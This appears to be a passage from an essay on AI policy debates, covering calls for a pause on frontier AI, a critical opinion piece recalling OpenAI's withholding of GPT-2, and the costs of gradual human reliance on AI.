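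Mowshowitz wanted Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties joined it. This question is nearly the single-owner test. If Amodei would reject even that pause, he has made a judgement about benefits and risks that better coordination would not change.

Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, disagreed with that judgement. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so they believe an international agreement is probably necessary. They favour pausing as soon as possible and then trying hard to negotiate one. Their dispute with Amodei is partly about unknown facts, such as how long it would take to make superintelligent AI safe, so lack of knowledge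 is still an obstacle even among people who agree that the danger is serious.

Others doubt that the danger justifies much restraint. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026), an opinion piece, recalls that OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, for fear that people would use it for fake news and spam. The model now looks primitive, and the feared harm did not arrive. The piece accepts that AI poses real risks but asks for evidence for each new warning. One false alarm about a much weaker system is weak evidence about current ones, some of which have broken into real organisations. But it helps explain why politicians might discount an accurate warning.

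Nobody has yet shown that a slow loss of influence is under way, so the tests can only suggest what would happen if the early signs turned out to be real. A person who learned that she had let Claude make her personal decisions could stop, and she would get the whole benefit, unless she preferred things as they were. But an employer who learned that AI was leaving too few beginners to become future experts would have to pay the full cost of hiring and training more, and his rivals could hire them away once they were skilled.
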